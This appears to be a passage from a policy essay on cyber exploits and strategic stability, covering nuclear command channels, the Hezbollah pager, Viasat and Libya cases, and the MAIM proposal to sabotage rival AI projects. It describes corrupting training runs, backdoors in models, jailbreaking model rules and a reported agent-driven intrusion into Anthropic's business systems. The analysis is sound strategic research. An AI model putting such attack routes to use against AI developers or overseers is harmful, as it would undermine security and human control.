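Spare channels make a launch order harder to block. Suppose B has three independent ways to send the order, and A has a 95% chance of blocking each. A's chance of blocking all three is 0.95³, or about 86%, which is below the 91% that A needed in the earlier example. If the three channels share a piece of software, one exploit might block them all, and the extra channels would add little. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore recommend using different kinds of components, and Schneider recommends varied weapons and guidance systems for similar reasons.

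B would also have to convince A that the channels exist. B could show A that it has aircraft, cables and satellites for this purpose without explaining how each works. This is easier than proving that an AI model has no flaws, because the protection comes from the number and variety of the channels.

### Could states agree not to hack nuclear command?

An agreement to leave each other's NC3 alone would address the problem more directly. Both sides would gain if it removed the fear of a disabled deterrent and the temptation to take advantage of one. But the agreement would have to survive a severe crisis, and in the second scenario most teams with an exploit used it even when they knew that Other State could do the same to them.

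Verification is an even greater obstacle. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot detect an exploit stored on a laptop. A cannot prove that it has no exploit. If A sent inspectors to check B's command system for A's malware, they would learn a great deal about how to attack that system. Gartzke and Lindsay also expect the United States to keep preparing such attacks even if it signed an agreement not to, so that it could limit the damage if deterrence failed. Schneider and colleagues likewise note that a government would have to restrain itself without knowing whether its rival was doing the same.

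The parties would also need to agree on what counts as NC3. If B's satellites serve both its conventional targeting AI and its nuclear warning system, an attack that A considers legitimate could violate the agreement. B could solve this by separating the two networks, but according to Schneider, separation makes a deliberate attacker more certain about its target. It would therefore be safest to separate the networks and add spare channels at the same time, which would be expensive.

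A government can still adopt some restraint on its own. Gartzke and Lindsay suggest requiring the US president and the secretary of defence to understand and approve any operation against another country's NC3. This would not reassure a rival much, but it could stop a cyber unit from breaking into a nuclear command system before the government has considered how the rival might react. Leaders would also have time, before a crisis, to ask what evidence supports the exploit's promised chance of success.

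## Three real operations and the fear of losing access

Most players in the wargame used their exploit because of what it could do, and nobody was hurt if they chose badly. Governments have faced similar choices with lives at stake. In September 2024 Israel blew up thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group in Lebanon. In February 2022 Russia disabled part of the Viasat satellite network as it invaded Ukraine. In 2011 the United States considered opening its air campaign in Libya with a cyberattack and decided against it. Because none of these operations targeted an AI system, they are evidence of how leaders treat secret access that may not last, but not of how long access to an AI would last.

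### The pagers in Lebanon

The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, began with walkie-talkies. Hezbollah bought about 15,000 of them from 2015 onward without knowing they contained explosives, according to The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised*. The Mossad later decided it also needed a device that Hezbollah's members always carried. Eichner's *Mossad head speaks for first time about Hezbollah pager operation* reports that David Barnea, then the agency's head, said in a speech that the first 500 pagers reached Lebanon just weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023.

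Hezbollah started firing rockets at Israel the next day. On October 11, Israeli leaders discussed using the devices to open a war in Lebanon. The defence minister, Yoav Gallant, favoured this, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu refused. Netanyahu later said that only 100 to 150 pagers were available at that point, according to Jewish Insider's *Gallant* (2025). The Jerusalem Post reported that he also said "we would have drowned" in a war on two fronts. Most of the walkie-talkies were in warehouses, where they would have hurt few people.

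Israel's weapon was still growing, so Axelrod and Iliev's model, which treats an exploit as either working or not, describes the situation poorly. Schramm and colleagues' game is closer, since its player keeps waiting as long as another period adds more to the weapon than the player risks losing. Hezbollah had about 5,000 pagers by September 2024, so if deliveries were steady, each month added just under 400. With 500 pagers in place, another month was worth waiting for unless the chance of discovery that month was above about 43%. That limit fell to about 7% once there were 5,000. This rough calculation counts only the number of pagers, but it shows how success in planting a weapon can increase the pressure to use it.

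More pagers also made discovery more likely. A former commander in Israel's internal security service told The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by Jewish World Review, that a single accidental explosion would have been enough to expose the operation. If each pager had a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding by accident each month (an invented figure), the chance of at least one explosion in a month would be about 0.5% with 500 pagers and 5% with 5,000.

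Israel used force to protect the secret before it used the pagers. Ynet's *New details reveal how Israel protected Hezbollah pager operation after suspicions emerged* (2026) reports Gallant's account, which Israel's military censor had held back for more than a year. Gallant said that Israel killed a Hezbollah member who suspected the pagers, then destroyed testing equipment that had arrived in Lebanon. He said it also hit other targets so that Hezbollah would not guess the reason. In the timing models, the owner of an exploit can only use it or wait, but Israel made its exploit last longer. Doing this could be dangerous between two states, because if A killed one of B's engineers to protect its access to B's targeting system, it might start a war before it had decided whether to fight one.

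The protection eventually failed. According to The Times of Israel's summary of a New York Times investigation, Israel learned on September 11 that some devices had gone to Iran for inspection. Netanyahu met his security chiefs on September 16 to decide whether to "use it or lose it", and the pagers exploded the next day. *How Israel assassinated the Hezbollah operative who uncovered the pager plot* (Cregor, 2026) quotes Gallant describing the choice in similar terms: "either you activate or it's exposed within a short time".

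Netanyahu describes an even tighter deadline. In Ynet's *Iran was set to scan Hezbollah pagers*, he recalls learning in the third week of September that Hezbollah had sent three pagers to Iran and that scanning them would take a day. If Israel had known since September 11, however, the operation had already gone undetected for most of a week. The pagers may not have reached the scanner yet, or one of the accounts may have the date wrong, but either way Israel's leaders had time to argue about what to do.

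People who knew about the same deadline disagreed about whether it was a good enough reason to act. Netanyahu says the options included waiting to see what happened to the pagers, launching a broader assault, and combining the two. Barnea said there were two schools of thought at the meeting, both reasonable at the time, and that Netanyahu decided against the prevailing one. According to The Washington Times (2024), Israeli media reported that he had overruled senior defence and political figures.

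Setting off the pagers put Israel's rigged walkie-talkies at risk of discovery. Gallant said Israel learned the next day that Hezbollah suspected the walkie-talkies, so Israel detonated them too. About 200 had the intended effect, while the rest blew up in storage. Gallant called this "a big miss", because the walkie-talkies held more explosives than the pagers and were meant to be the main attack. The dead included a child, and estimates of the toll from the two days range from at least 40 dead and 2,900 injured (L'Orient Today, *Eliminating Nasrallah 'broke the Axis of Resistance,' says Benjamin Netanyahu*) to 59 dead and roughly 4,500 injured (Cregor).

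### How reliable is the "use it or lose it" story?

*Timing of Hizbullah Beeper Blasts Not Due to Plan Being Exposed* (Bob, 2024), published a week after the explosions, reported that Israel had planned the timing carefully and that no sudden discovery had forced it to act. Axios' *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation* (2024) quoted an American official who said it was "a use it or lose it moment". Both articles relied on anonymous sources. The American official was repeating the reason Israel had given Washington, and a sudden emergency is also a convenient excuse for not consulting an ally.

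The later accounts are more convincing, mainly because Netanyahu and Gallant agree. Netanyahu had fired Gallant, and they still dispute whether Israel should have attacked in October 2023, but both say that the inspection forced the date. Neither is a neutral witness. Gallant's remarks became public with the release of *Paging Hezbollah*, a documentary that spends much of its second half on Netanyahu's decisions. Bogen (2026), in *Mossad secrets or Netanyahu propaganda?*, notes that the film's publicity campaign began shortly before an Israeli election and that its makers would not disclose who had paid for it. The claim that discovery was close is better supported than any claim about who deserves credit for the response.

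The most useful lesson for B may be how to inspect its systems without prompting an attack. The nearest AI equivalent of a rigged pager is a backdoor that B is about to scan for. Hezbollah's inspection prompted an attack because Israel could see it happening. Hezbollah could have told its members to put their pagers away while Iran tested three of them. B could take a suspect model out of service before scanning it, or run the scan on computers that A cannot watch.

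### An earlier attack or a new war

Losing access can change when leaders launch an attack they have already decided on, or it can lead them into a conflict they would otherwise have avoided. Only the second effect would confirm the more alarming predictions about fragile AI. Telling the two apart requires asking what the leaders would have done if their access had been permanent.

Israel and Hezbollah had already been exchanging fire for eleven months, but the inspection may have caused the much larger war that followed. Israel began a heavy bombing campaign within a week, killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, on September 27 and then invaded. L'Orient Today gives a provisional Lebanese count of more than 4,000 deaths between October 2023 and the ceasefire in November 2024.

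Netanyahu says that Israel had planned the campaign for October and launched it three weeks early, while the army still needed time to prepare. If Israel would have carried out that plan anyway, the deadline changed only the date, but it is not certain that it would have. In August, Barnea and the heads of military intelligence were still urging a short campaign, which suggests that Netanyahu had not yet agreed to one, and he had already turned down a war in Lebanon once. A former Israeli official told Axios that the pagers were meant as the opening blow of an all-out war. Once they had exploded, Israel had a strong reason to start that war before Hezbollah recovered. Gartzke and Lindsay similarly argue that an attack on nuclear command makes sense only if a larger strike follows.

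Netanyahu might have kept hesitating if nobody had inspected the pagers. If so, the fear of losing them turned a limited conflict into a full-scale war. The public evidence is not enough to settle this, but it does show that Israel had unusually little to lose by acting, because Hezbollah was already firing rockets and had no nuclear weapons. A's leaders would lose far more by attacking a nuclear-armed state with which they were at peace.

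### Viasat and the invasion of Ukraine

Viasat, an American company, provided internet service in Ukraine and much of Europe through its KA-SAT satellite. Its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) dates the first malicious traffic to about 03:02 UTC on February 24, 2022. The traffic came from modems in Ukraine and made it hard for other modems to stay online. From about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network over 45 minutes. Britain, the European Union and the United States blamed Russian military intelligence. Computer Weekly's *NCSC pins Viasat cyber attack on Russia* reports that the attack began about an hour before the invasion and that the Ukrainian military was probably the main target.

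The attackers had entered through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect remotely. They then reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems and sent legitimate commands that overwrote the modems' memory. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* reports that a Viasat executive later said the attackers knew the system in detail. This suggests they had studied it well before the invasion.

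An engineer could have shut the attackers out at any time by correcting the configuration. But Viasat describes no sign that anyone was about to do this, and the Russian planners' reasoning and alternatives are not public. The invasion is enough to explain the timing. Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours, and a factory reset could restore the modems. If Russia had attacked a month earlier, Ukraine would have had time to recover and a warning that something worse might follow. A's six-hour exploit against B's targeting system would likewise give B a warning and time to recover if A used it too early.

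Russia had spent months massing troops on Ukraine's border, and it seems very unlikely that a repaired VPN would have changed its decision to invade. The attack's military value is also uncertain. CCDCOE's *Viasat attack (2022)*, a case record from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, cites a Ukrainian official's description of a "huge loss in communications", but Russia still failed to take Kyiv. Much of the disruption was outside Ukraine. Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe.

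### The cyberattack on Libya that did not happen

In March 2011 the United States was about to lead air strikes on Libya, whose missile batteries threatened the attacking aircraft. Schmitt and Shanker revealed in *U.S. Debated Cyberwarfare in Attack Plan on Libya* that the Obama administration had considered breaking into the Libyan government's networks to stop early-warning radars from passing information to the missile crews. This is close to what A could do to B's targeting system, though Libya's system is not known to have used AI.

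Officials feared that a cyberattack on Libya's air defences would set a precedent for Russia and China, and could not agree whether the president needed to inform Congress. They also doubted that the attack could be ready in time, according to *U.S. Debated Cyberwarfare Against Libya* (2011). American surveillance had located the air defences, so the United States bombed them instead. A senior defence official quoted in *US weighed cyber attack in Libya war* (2011) said the administration had never been "close to pulling the trigger".

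The doubts about timing suggest that the United States did not have a working exploit ready. Its problem was almost the reverse of Israel's, because the war was approaching faster than its hackers could prepare. After such an experience, a government may decide to break into its rivals' networks years in advance, as Hoffman predicts for networks guarded by AI.

The administration's other reasons are less persuasive. A commentary in Lawfare and Brookings argues that if hacking the radars would have counted as "hostilities" under American law, so would bombing them, and that Stuxnet and several other operations had already set the precedent. If that is right, the practical reasons probably mattered more. Libya's air defences were dangerous but not especially strong, and missiles could destroy them without hacking. An exploit is worth only what it adds to the next-best weapon, so a strong state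 may have little reason to hurry even when its access is about to expire.

### How rare are preemptive wars?

Three operations are too few to show how often leaders give in to a deadline. Historians have a much longer record of wars that began because one side feared being struck first. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter called a war preemptive if it began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked very soon. According to an essay from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, he found only three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. The essay argues that such wars are rare because rivals can seldom be certain whether the other side's preparations are aggressive or defensive.

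This is reassuring about B, which might fire early because it thinks A is about to blind its missile crews. It is less reassuring about A, whose motive is preventive, because preventive wars seem to be much more common. Of 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars, 19–33% were preemptive or preventive, depending on the coding rules. Reiter's three wars could account for only a small part of that. Israel's attack on Hezbollah would not appear in either count, because Hezbollah is not a state. It also isn't clearly preemptive or preventive, since Israel's immediate fear was of losing a weapon.

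Bargaining theory offers another explanation of why preemptive wars are rare, and a reason not to be too comforted by their rarity. Suppose A and B are disputing territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses worth 15 by fighting. Each expects 50 − 15 = 35 from war, so any division of the territory that gives A between 35 and 65 is better for both.

If striking first raises A's chance of winning to 60%, A will not accept less than 45, but B will concede up to 65, so a deal is still possible. If an exploit raises A's chance to 85%, A will not accept less than 70, and no deal is possible. Striking first rules out a deal only when its advantage exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, which here are 30. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues that it rarely does. Against a nuclear-armed rival, only an attack that prevented most of the retaliation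 could give an advantage close to those costs.

Even the smaller advantage narrows the range of acceptable deals from 30 points to 20. The two sides are then more likely to fail to agree for some other reason, such as misjudging each other's strength. If B does not know about A's exploit, it may offer 40, think this generous and be surprised when A attacks. Historians might blame the war on B's stubbornness, and they would not count it as preemptive.

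Counting wars also leaves out the crises that ended peacefully. Reiter's figure measures how many wars were preemptive. Judging how dangerous a first-strike advantage is would require knowing how many states had one and did not use it.

### The exploits that nobody hears about

That missing figure is even harder to obtain for secret exploits. The public learned about the pagers because they exploded in shops and homes, and about Viasat because customers lost their internet connections. When a government lets an exploit expire, there is usually no visible effect.

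Suppose states hold 100 exploits that are about to expire, and they use five and let the other 95 lapse. If all five attacks become public and journalists learn about two of the lapsed exploits, the public record will contain seven cases. States will appear to use about 71% of their expiring exploits, when the true figure is 5%.

The few unused plans known to the public emerged through leaks or political quarrels. Sanger and Mazzetti (2016), in *U.S. Had Cyberattack Planned if Iran Nuclear Negotiations Failed*, described Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if diplomacy failed and a conflict followed. The United States shelved it after the 2015 nuclear deal. Some of the access behind the plan had presumably begun to decay by then, but the United States preferred peace to using it. Naharnet's *Eisenkot claims worked on attack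 '50 times bigger' than pagers operation* (2026) reported a claim made that October by Gadi Eisenkot, a former Israeli army chief. He said that he had worked on an attack 50 times larger than the pager operation and that Netanyahu had been afraid to launch it. Eisenkot was Netanyahu's main rival in the coming election, so the scale he gave deserves some scepticism.

Secrecy could also hide cases that support the theory, because a government that went to war when its exploit was about to expire would probably give the public a more respectable reason. But its real motive would be harder to conceal than an exploit it never used, since wars attract investigations and ministers quarrel. American officials were explaining the timing of the pager attack to reporters within a day. Leaders therefore probably act on expiring access less often than the known cases suggest, though nobody outside the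 intelligence agencies can tell how much less.

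## Sabotaging a rival's AI project before it is secured

Besides blinding or fooling an AI system that B already uses, A could attack the project that is building B's next one. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of such sabotage could help keep the peace, an idea they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

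### How the proposal is meant to work

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. A state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons its rivals could not match, or even find a way around their nuclear deterrents. It might develop superintelligence through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A small lead could then grow very quickly. Rivals would also be in danger if the leading state lost control of its AI.

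*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) predicts that powerful states will threaten sabotage in these circumstances whether or not anyone recommends it. MAIM is therefore partly a forecast and partly advice on making those threats more predictable.

Suppose B is about to hand its AI research over to AI. A would begin by spying on the project. If A disliked what it saw, it might secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack the project's computers, then bomb data centres or the power stations that supply them. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives B a chance to stop. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* adds more extreme options, including assassinating researchers and exploding a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics across a continent.

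Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM, A would sabotage B's project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can therefore work even if B doesn't know who attacked it, because the prospect of losing the project is a deterrent by itself. The closest parallel they give is the American effort to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. They hope mutual vulnerability would eventually lead the two sides to accept inspections and develop AI more slowly.

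### Detection, access and a threshold

A has to find out what B's project can do while there is still time to stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal understates how hard this is. MIRI, a research institute that favours stopping advanced AI development altogether, gives some reasons in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Developers often cannot predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws, and they may improve it considerably after training. A's spies would have to make the same judgments from abroad. Inspections would help, but MIRI finds this part of the proposal circular because A would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat and a believable threat to obtain inspections.

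A also needs a way to do serious damage. Hendrycks and Khoja think it has several, because the largest data centres give off too much heat to put underground easily, the supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax". MIRI replies that developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier saved copy, and that an attack on the chips would have to reach many kinds of hardware under different owners. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them.

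But A may only need a delay. In their critique *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country could get far enough ahead to dominate the others, partly because the United States and China are probably only months apart. If the gap is that small, a six-month setback could erase the lead that worried A, though it would do much less if B were already years ahead.

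Both sides need some idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully automated AI research as the threshold. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a state could react, and that its rival could approach the threshold in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that vague thresholds can deter too. For example, nobody has caused a blackout of the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly how it would respond. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a blackout is obvious, whereas a rise in AI's share of research from 80 to 90% might not be.

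Delaney estimates how likely the forecast is to come true, taking the United States as the leader. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, there is a 60% chance that it will delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives the forecast about a 25% chance of coming true. The estimates are one analyst's judgments, and treating them as independent is a simplification, since Delaney accepts that China's willingness to attack depends on how it expects the United States to respond.

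### Why closing access favours early sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only while each side can sabotage the other's project. Suppose state A learns that its rival, state B, will move its training to a guarded underground site next year, cut the site off from the internet and spread the remaining work over dozens of secret locations. A's hackers and missiles might then be useless, although B is still far from superintelligence. A has to choose between attacking now and waiting until it knows whether the project is dangerous.

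A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let *q* be the chance that B's project would seriously threaten A, *L* the harm to A if it did, *c* the cost of sabotage, including retaliation, and *P* the chance that A's access lasts another year. Assume that sabotage works and that A will know by next year whether the project is dangerous. If A acts now, it pays *c*. If it waits, its expected cost is

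*q*[*Pc* + (1 − *P*)*L*],

because it will either sabotage a dangerous project later or find that it no longer can. With invented values of 100 for *L* and 10 for *c*, and a 20% chance of danger, waiting costs only 2 if access is sure to last. If access has an even chance of lasting, waiting costs 11, so A should act now.

The table shows how low the chance of keeping access must fall before A should sabotage the project early.

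| Chance that the project is dangerous | Covert sabotage, cost 10 | Air strike, cost 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | never | never |
| 20% | below 56% | never |
| 50% | below 89% | below 57% |

Fear of B's future power is enough to make A sabotage the project even if A's access is permanent, though A can then wait and act only if the evidence suggests danger. If the access will expire, A acts before it knows whether its fear is justified. If each project has a 20% chance of being dangerous, four out of five early attacks would hit projects that would never have threatened anyone.

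Even with excellent access, A would have limited time to decide whether to attack, because a superintelligent AI might be able to protect itself and its owner. If A still didn't know whether the project was dangerous when that time ran out, it would have to either attack on a guess or accept the result.

The calculation probably overstates the case for acting early, because it assumes that sabotage ends the threat. If sabotage only delays B by six months, A may prefer to wait and cause the delay when it matters most. A could also lose a better opportunity later by using its access now, as with the perishable exploits in Axelrod and Iliev's model.

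### Critics and replies

The best-known criticism of MAIM came from *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 commentary by Michael Mazarr and two other RAND researchers. According to Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the commentary argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Each side would be so unsure when the other had become dangerous that both would watch for signs "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

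Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence could lead to a premature attack, but say that racing for superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. That is a fair reply about motive, since a state would fear its rival's project even if no one had ever written about deterrence. But governments also prepare for the policies they adopt, and a state that had spent years placing malware in its rival's data centres would have more opportunities to attack prematurely.

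The proposal offers some protection against the timing problem. It advises states not to harden their projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation, and to talk regularly about what each side would not tolerate. In the calculation above, this keeps *P* high and lets A wait for evidence. However, B would have to accept leaving its most valuable project exposed to everyone else who might want to steal or wreck it.

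The RAND commentary also questioned whether the threat would deter B. B loses its project if it stops and loses about as much if it continues and A sabotages it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that B would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If B hardened its project and refused inspections, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions and could consider what to do next. This reply makes the countdown worse, because A is supposed to treat hardening as evidence that sabotage is justified, even though B may have hardened its project because it feared sabotage.

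Lonergan doubts that a rival's progress toward superintelligence could open windows of opportunity for a disarming preventive strike, an idea she attributes to the MAIM proposal. She argues that a state can hardly define the warning signs of a technology it cannot yet describe. The idea also assumes that development has a clear tipping point and that armed forces will quickly put a new capability to use, when they often take years. She thinks states would have more success deterring particular uses of military AI, much as they have deterred some specific cyberattacks but not the development of cyberweapons. But she allows that a credible threat to power supplies, data centres or access to chips could influence a rival's decisions.

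RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House later collected a wider range of views in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). In one of its essays, James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI would allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, again because the attacker could not test its plan and the defender could use decoys. If A's leaders agreed, they would have much less to fear from B's project. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that if they believed such a strike was possible, they might attack the project even if they were wrong.

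Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem because it leads developers to neglect safety and security. Both could be right about different parts of A's decision. Openness would help A tell dangerous projects from harmless ones, but speed would leave it less time to do so.

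### How secure are AI developers?

The companies building the most advanced AI are private businesses that use much of the same office software as everyone else. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's DOGE efficiency office, reportedly exploited this in October 2026. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, wrote that Cathedral's AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software.

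The fullest account is *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of Washington Post reporting. Cathedral, an AI startup, was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. It spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. It then tried commercial tools that Anthropic and other companies use for sales and administration, and its agents got in within 12 hours. They reached meeting records, salary details, some customers' contact details and internal Slack conversations about advanced models.

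They did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Cathedral, which sells security tools, called the test a warning to American business, while Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not fully disclosing what it had done. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request. He thought that the problem was real and common to many companies, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

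For MAIM, the intrusion is much better evidence about spying than about sabotage. A rival that could read researchers' conversations might learn what a new model could do and when the company planned to train the next one, which would help with detection. But nobody has shown that Cathedral could have corrupted a training run, and its attempts on Anthropic's software suggest that this would have been harder. A foreign intelligence service, however, could spend years trying instead of days and would not have to follow the rules of a bug bounty.

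How quickly Anthropic closed the route also matters. A flaw in a popular business tool might give access to several AI companies at once, but the tool's maker could end all of that access with a single fix. A state that knew of such a flaw would have reason to use it to read messages while it could, but little reason to rely on it to stop a project years later.

Another 2026 incident also involved a supplier. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* described a group that reached a restricted Anthropic model by guessing its online location, using information from a breach at Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI. The group reportedly asked the model only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid attracting attention. Its members could use the model without having a copy of it. However, the Go experiments showed that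 the ability to query a system repeatedly is much of what an attacker needs to find its weaknesses.

According to 凤凰网, hackers also broke into OpenAI in September with help from Claude, and in October the FBI arrested an employee accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. These cases support Hendrycks and Khoja's low opinion of security at AI companies, at least against espionage. They don't show whether an outsider could do lasting damage to a training run.

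### What each government seems to believe

A's decision depends on how long it expects its access to last, but there is little public evidence of how Washington and Beijing rate each other's AI security. A senior Trump administration official, speaking anonymously, told the Post that Cathedral's report had circulated within the government and raised national security concerns. The official was shocked that outsiders could so quickly enter sensitive systems at a company that controls something close to nuclear weapons material, and worried that foreign competitors might not be far behind a few young people with a new startup.

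This is one American official's opinion of American security, but it suggests that parts of the US government expect China to be able to breach companies' security, and so have a reason to press the companies to improve it. The administration was also working with Cathedral on exercises about AI-related confrontations. One of Cathedral's founders had earlier taken part, as the Pentagon's chief data officer, in official exercises on what would happen if a foreign power obtained the research of leading American AI companies. Those exercises concerned theft, which calls for different defences from sabotage.

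More is known about how Chinese experts see the race than about how they rate American security. Mazarr says most reports find no expectation in China that a moment of profound strategic disadvantage is approaching. Chinese experts tend to see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. On this evidence, Beijing's estimate of *q* is low, and it should have little interest in sabotage even if its access to American companies is about to close.

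*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power. If an American company tightened its security to keep out criminals, Beijing might therefore take it as a sign that the US government was preparing for an AI race.

### Promising restraint

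B could try to make its project less frightening by convincing A that it would never use superintelligence to destroy or subjugate other states. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this and find that most of the usual methods work badly.

Suppose a peaceful B would gain 200 from finishing its project safely, and an aggressive B would gain 1,000 because it would go on to dominate A. B could not prove its good intentions to A by spending a large sum in advance, because an aggressive B would pay any amount a peaceful B would, and only an aggressive B would pay more than 200.

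A deposit held by someone else is better, because B would lose it only by breaking its promise. The deposit would have to exceed 800, the extra gain from domination, to restrain the aggressive B in this example. Patell and Guest doubt that any deposit could easily be large enough when the prize is control of the world. Money that seems enormous today might also be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. A's leaders would also wonder who would govern B in five years, since even a sincere promise from the present government might not bind the next one.

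Reassuring A is easier if A is unsure about the danger to begin with. Suppose A sees an even chance that superintelligence could allow one state to dominate, an even chance that B will reach it first, and an even chance that B would then abuse its position. The combined chance is 12.5%. If inspections, treaties and years of diplomacy lowered the last figure from 50% to 30%, the total would fall to 7.5%. With the values used earlier, covert sabotage of a project that is about to be secured is worthwhile only above 10%, so modest reassurance would be enough to change A's decision.

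Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures of this kind, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how American AI models should behave. This would send a signal, but A would know that B could remove the rule or jailbreak the models.

Mazarr wants restraint from the would-be saboteur as well. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, but admits that the promise would not accomplish much alone because there is too little trust. The promise would also be as hard to verify as an agreement not to hack nuclear command systems.

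### Guarantees built into the chips

Technical guarantees might reassure A when promises would not. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an added processor, sealed against tampering, that could prove what each chip had been used for or prevent certain uses. B could then show A, without handing over its models, that it was keeping to an agreed limit on training. A could check this even if B's data centres were deep underground.

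A would first have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and expect similar suspicions about any security chip that one country designed. For rivals who cannot cooperate, they propose passing everything through two processors, one from each side. If the outputs differed, the device would lock, so a backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other had it too.

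Someone would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest physically examining one in every thousand finished devices. If B slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. They would have only a 0.1% chance of catching a single doctored device, and Aarne and Petrie note that one may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model. Sampling therefore protects better against a secret data centre than against theft, although they propose other checks at every stage of production.

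The main difficulty is that the technology may not be ready in time. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it might take several more years to develop, and governments would also have to account for the powerful existing chips that lack it. If B expects to finish its project or move it underground before then, the guarantees will arrive too late to reassure A.

### Hardening without starting a countdown

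Mazarr thinks MAIM draws the opposite of the correct lesson from the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM calls for both sides to remain vulnerable to a first strike. He proposes hiding, dispersing and defending AI facilities so that sabotage would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise aims to deter conflict by making the network of companies, chips and data centres behind American AI more resilient.

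If both sides completed such a programme, neither would gain much from sabotage or face a deadline for it. The danger is greatest while the work is under way, because A can see B's new site going up, knows roughly when it will open and has until then to act. Better protection against theft can add to the pressure. Delaney points out that a country that can steal its rival's models may never fall far behind, so it has less need to sabotage them. If B secures its models and its data centres in the same year, A loses the ability to catch up through theft and to slow B down through sabotage at about the same time.

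Delaney's advice therefore depends on the goal. Someone who wants MAIM to work should build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Someone who wants the United States to win the race should harden its data centres in advance, promise not to crush China and threaten severe retaliation for sabotage. Research on verification would be useful for either goal.

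The calculation above suggests that B can make hardening less dangerous by doing the work early, while A still regards the project as ordinary, and by not cutting off all of A's access on a single date. When A sees only a 10% chance that B's project is a threat, even certain loss of access does not justify sabotage, but at 50%, A might bomb the site before it opened. B could also offer inspections before the security measures are in place, so that A could still see what B was doing once it could no longer attack.

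If Mazarr is right about opinion in China, American companies still have time to tighten their security, and the break-ins of 2026 give them a reason to do so that has nothing to do with military rivalry. Rival countries would have far more cause for alarm if a company instead kept its plans on commercial office software for years, then moved under military protection in the same month that it automated its research.
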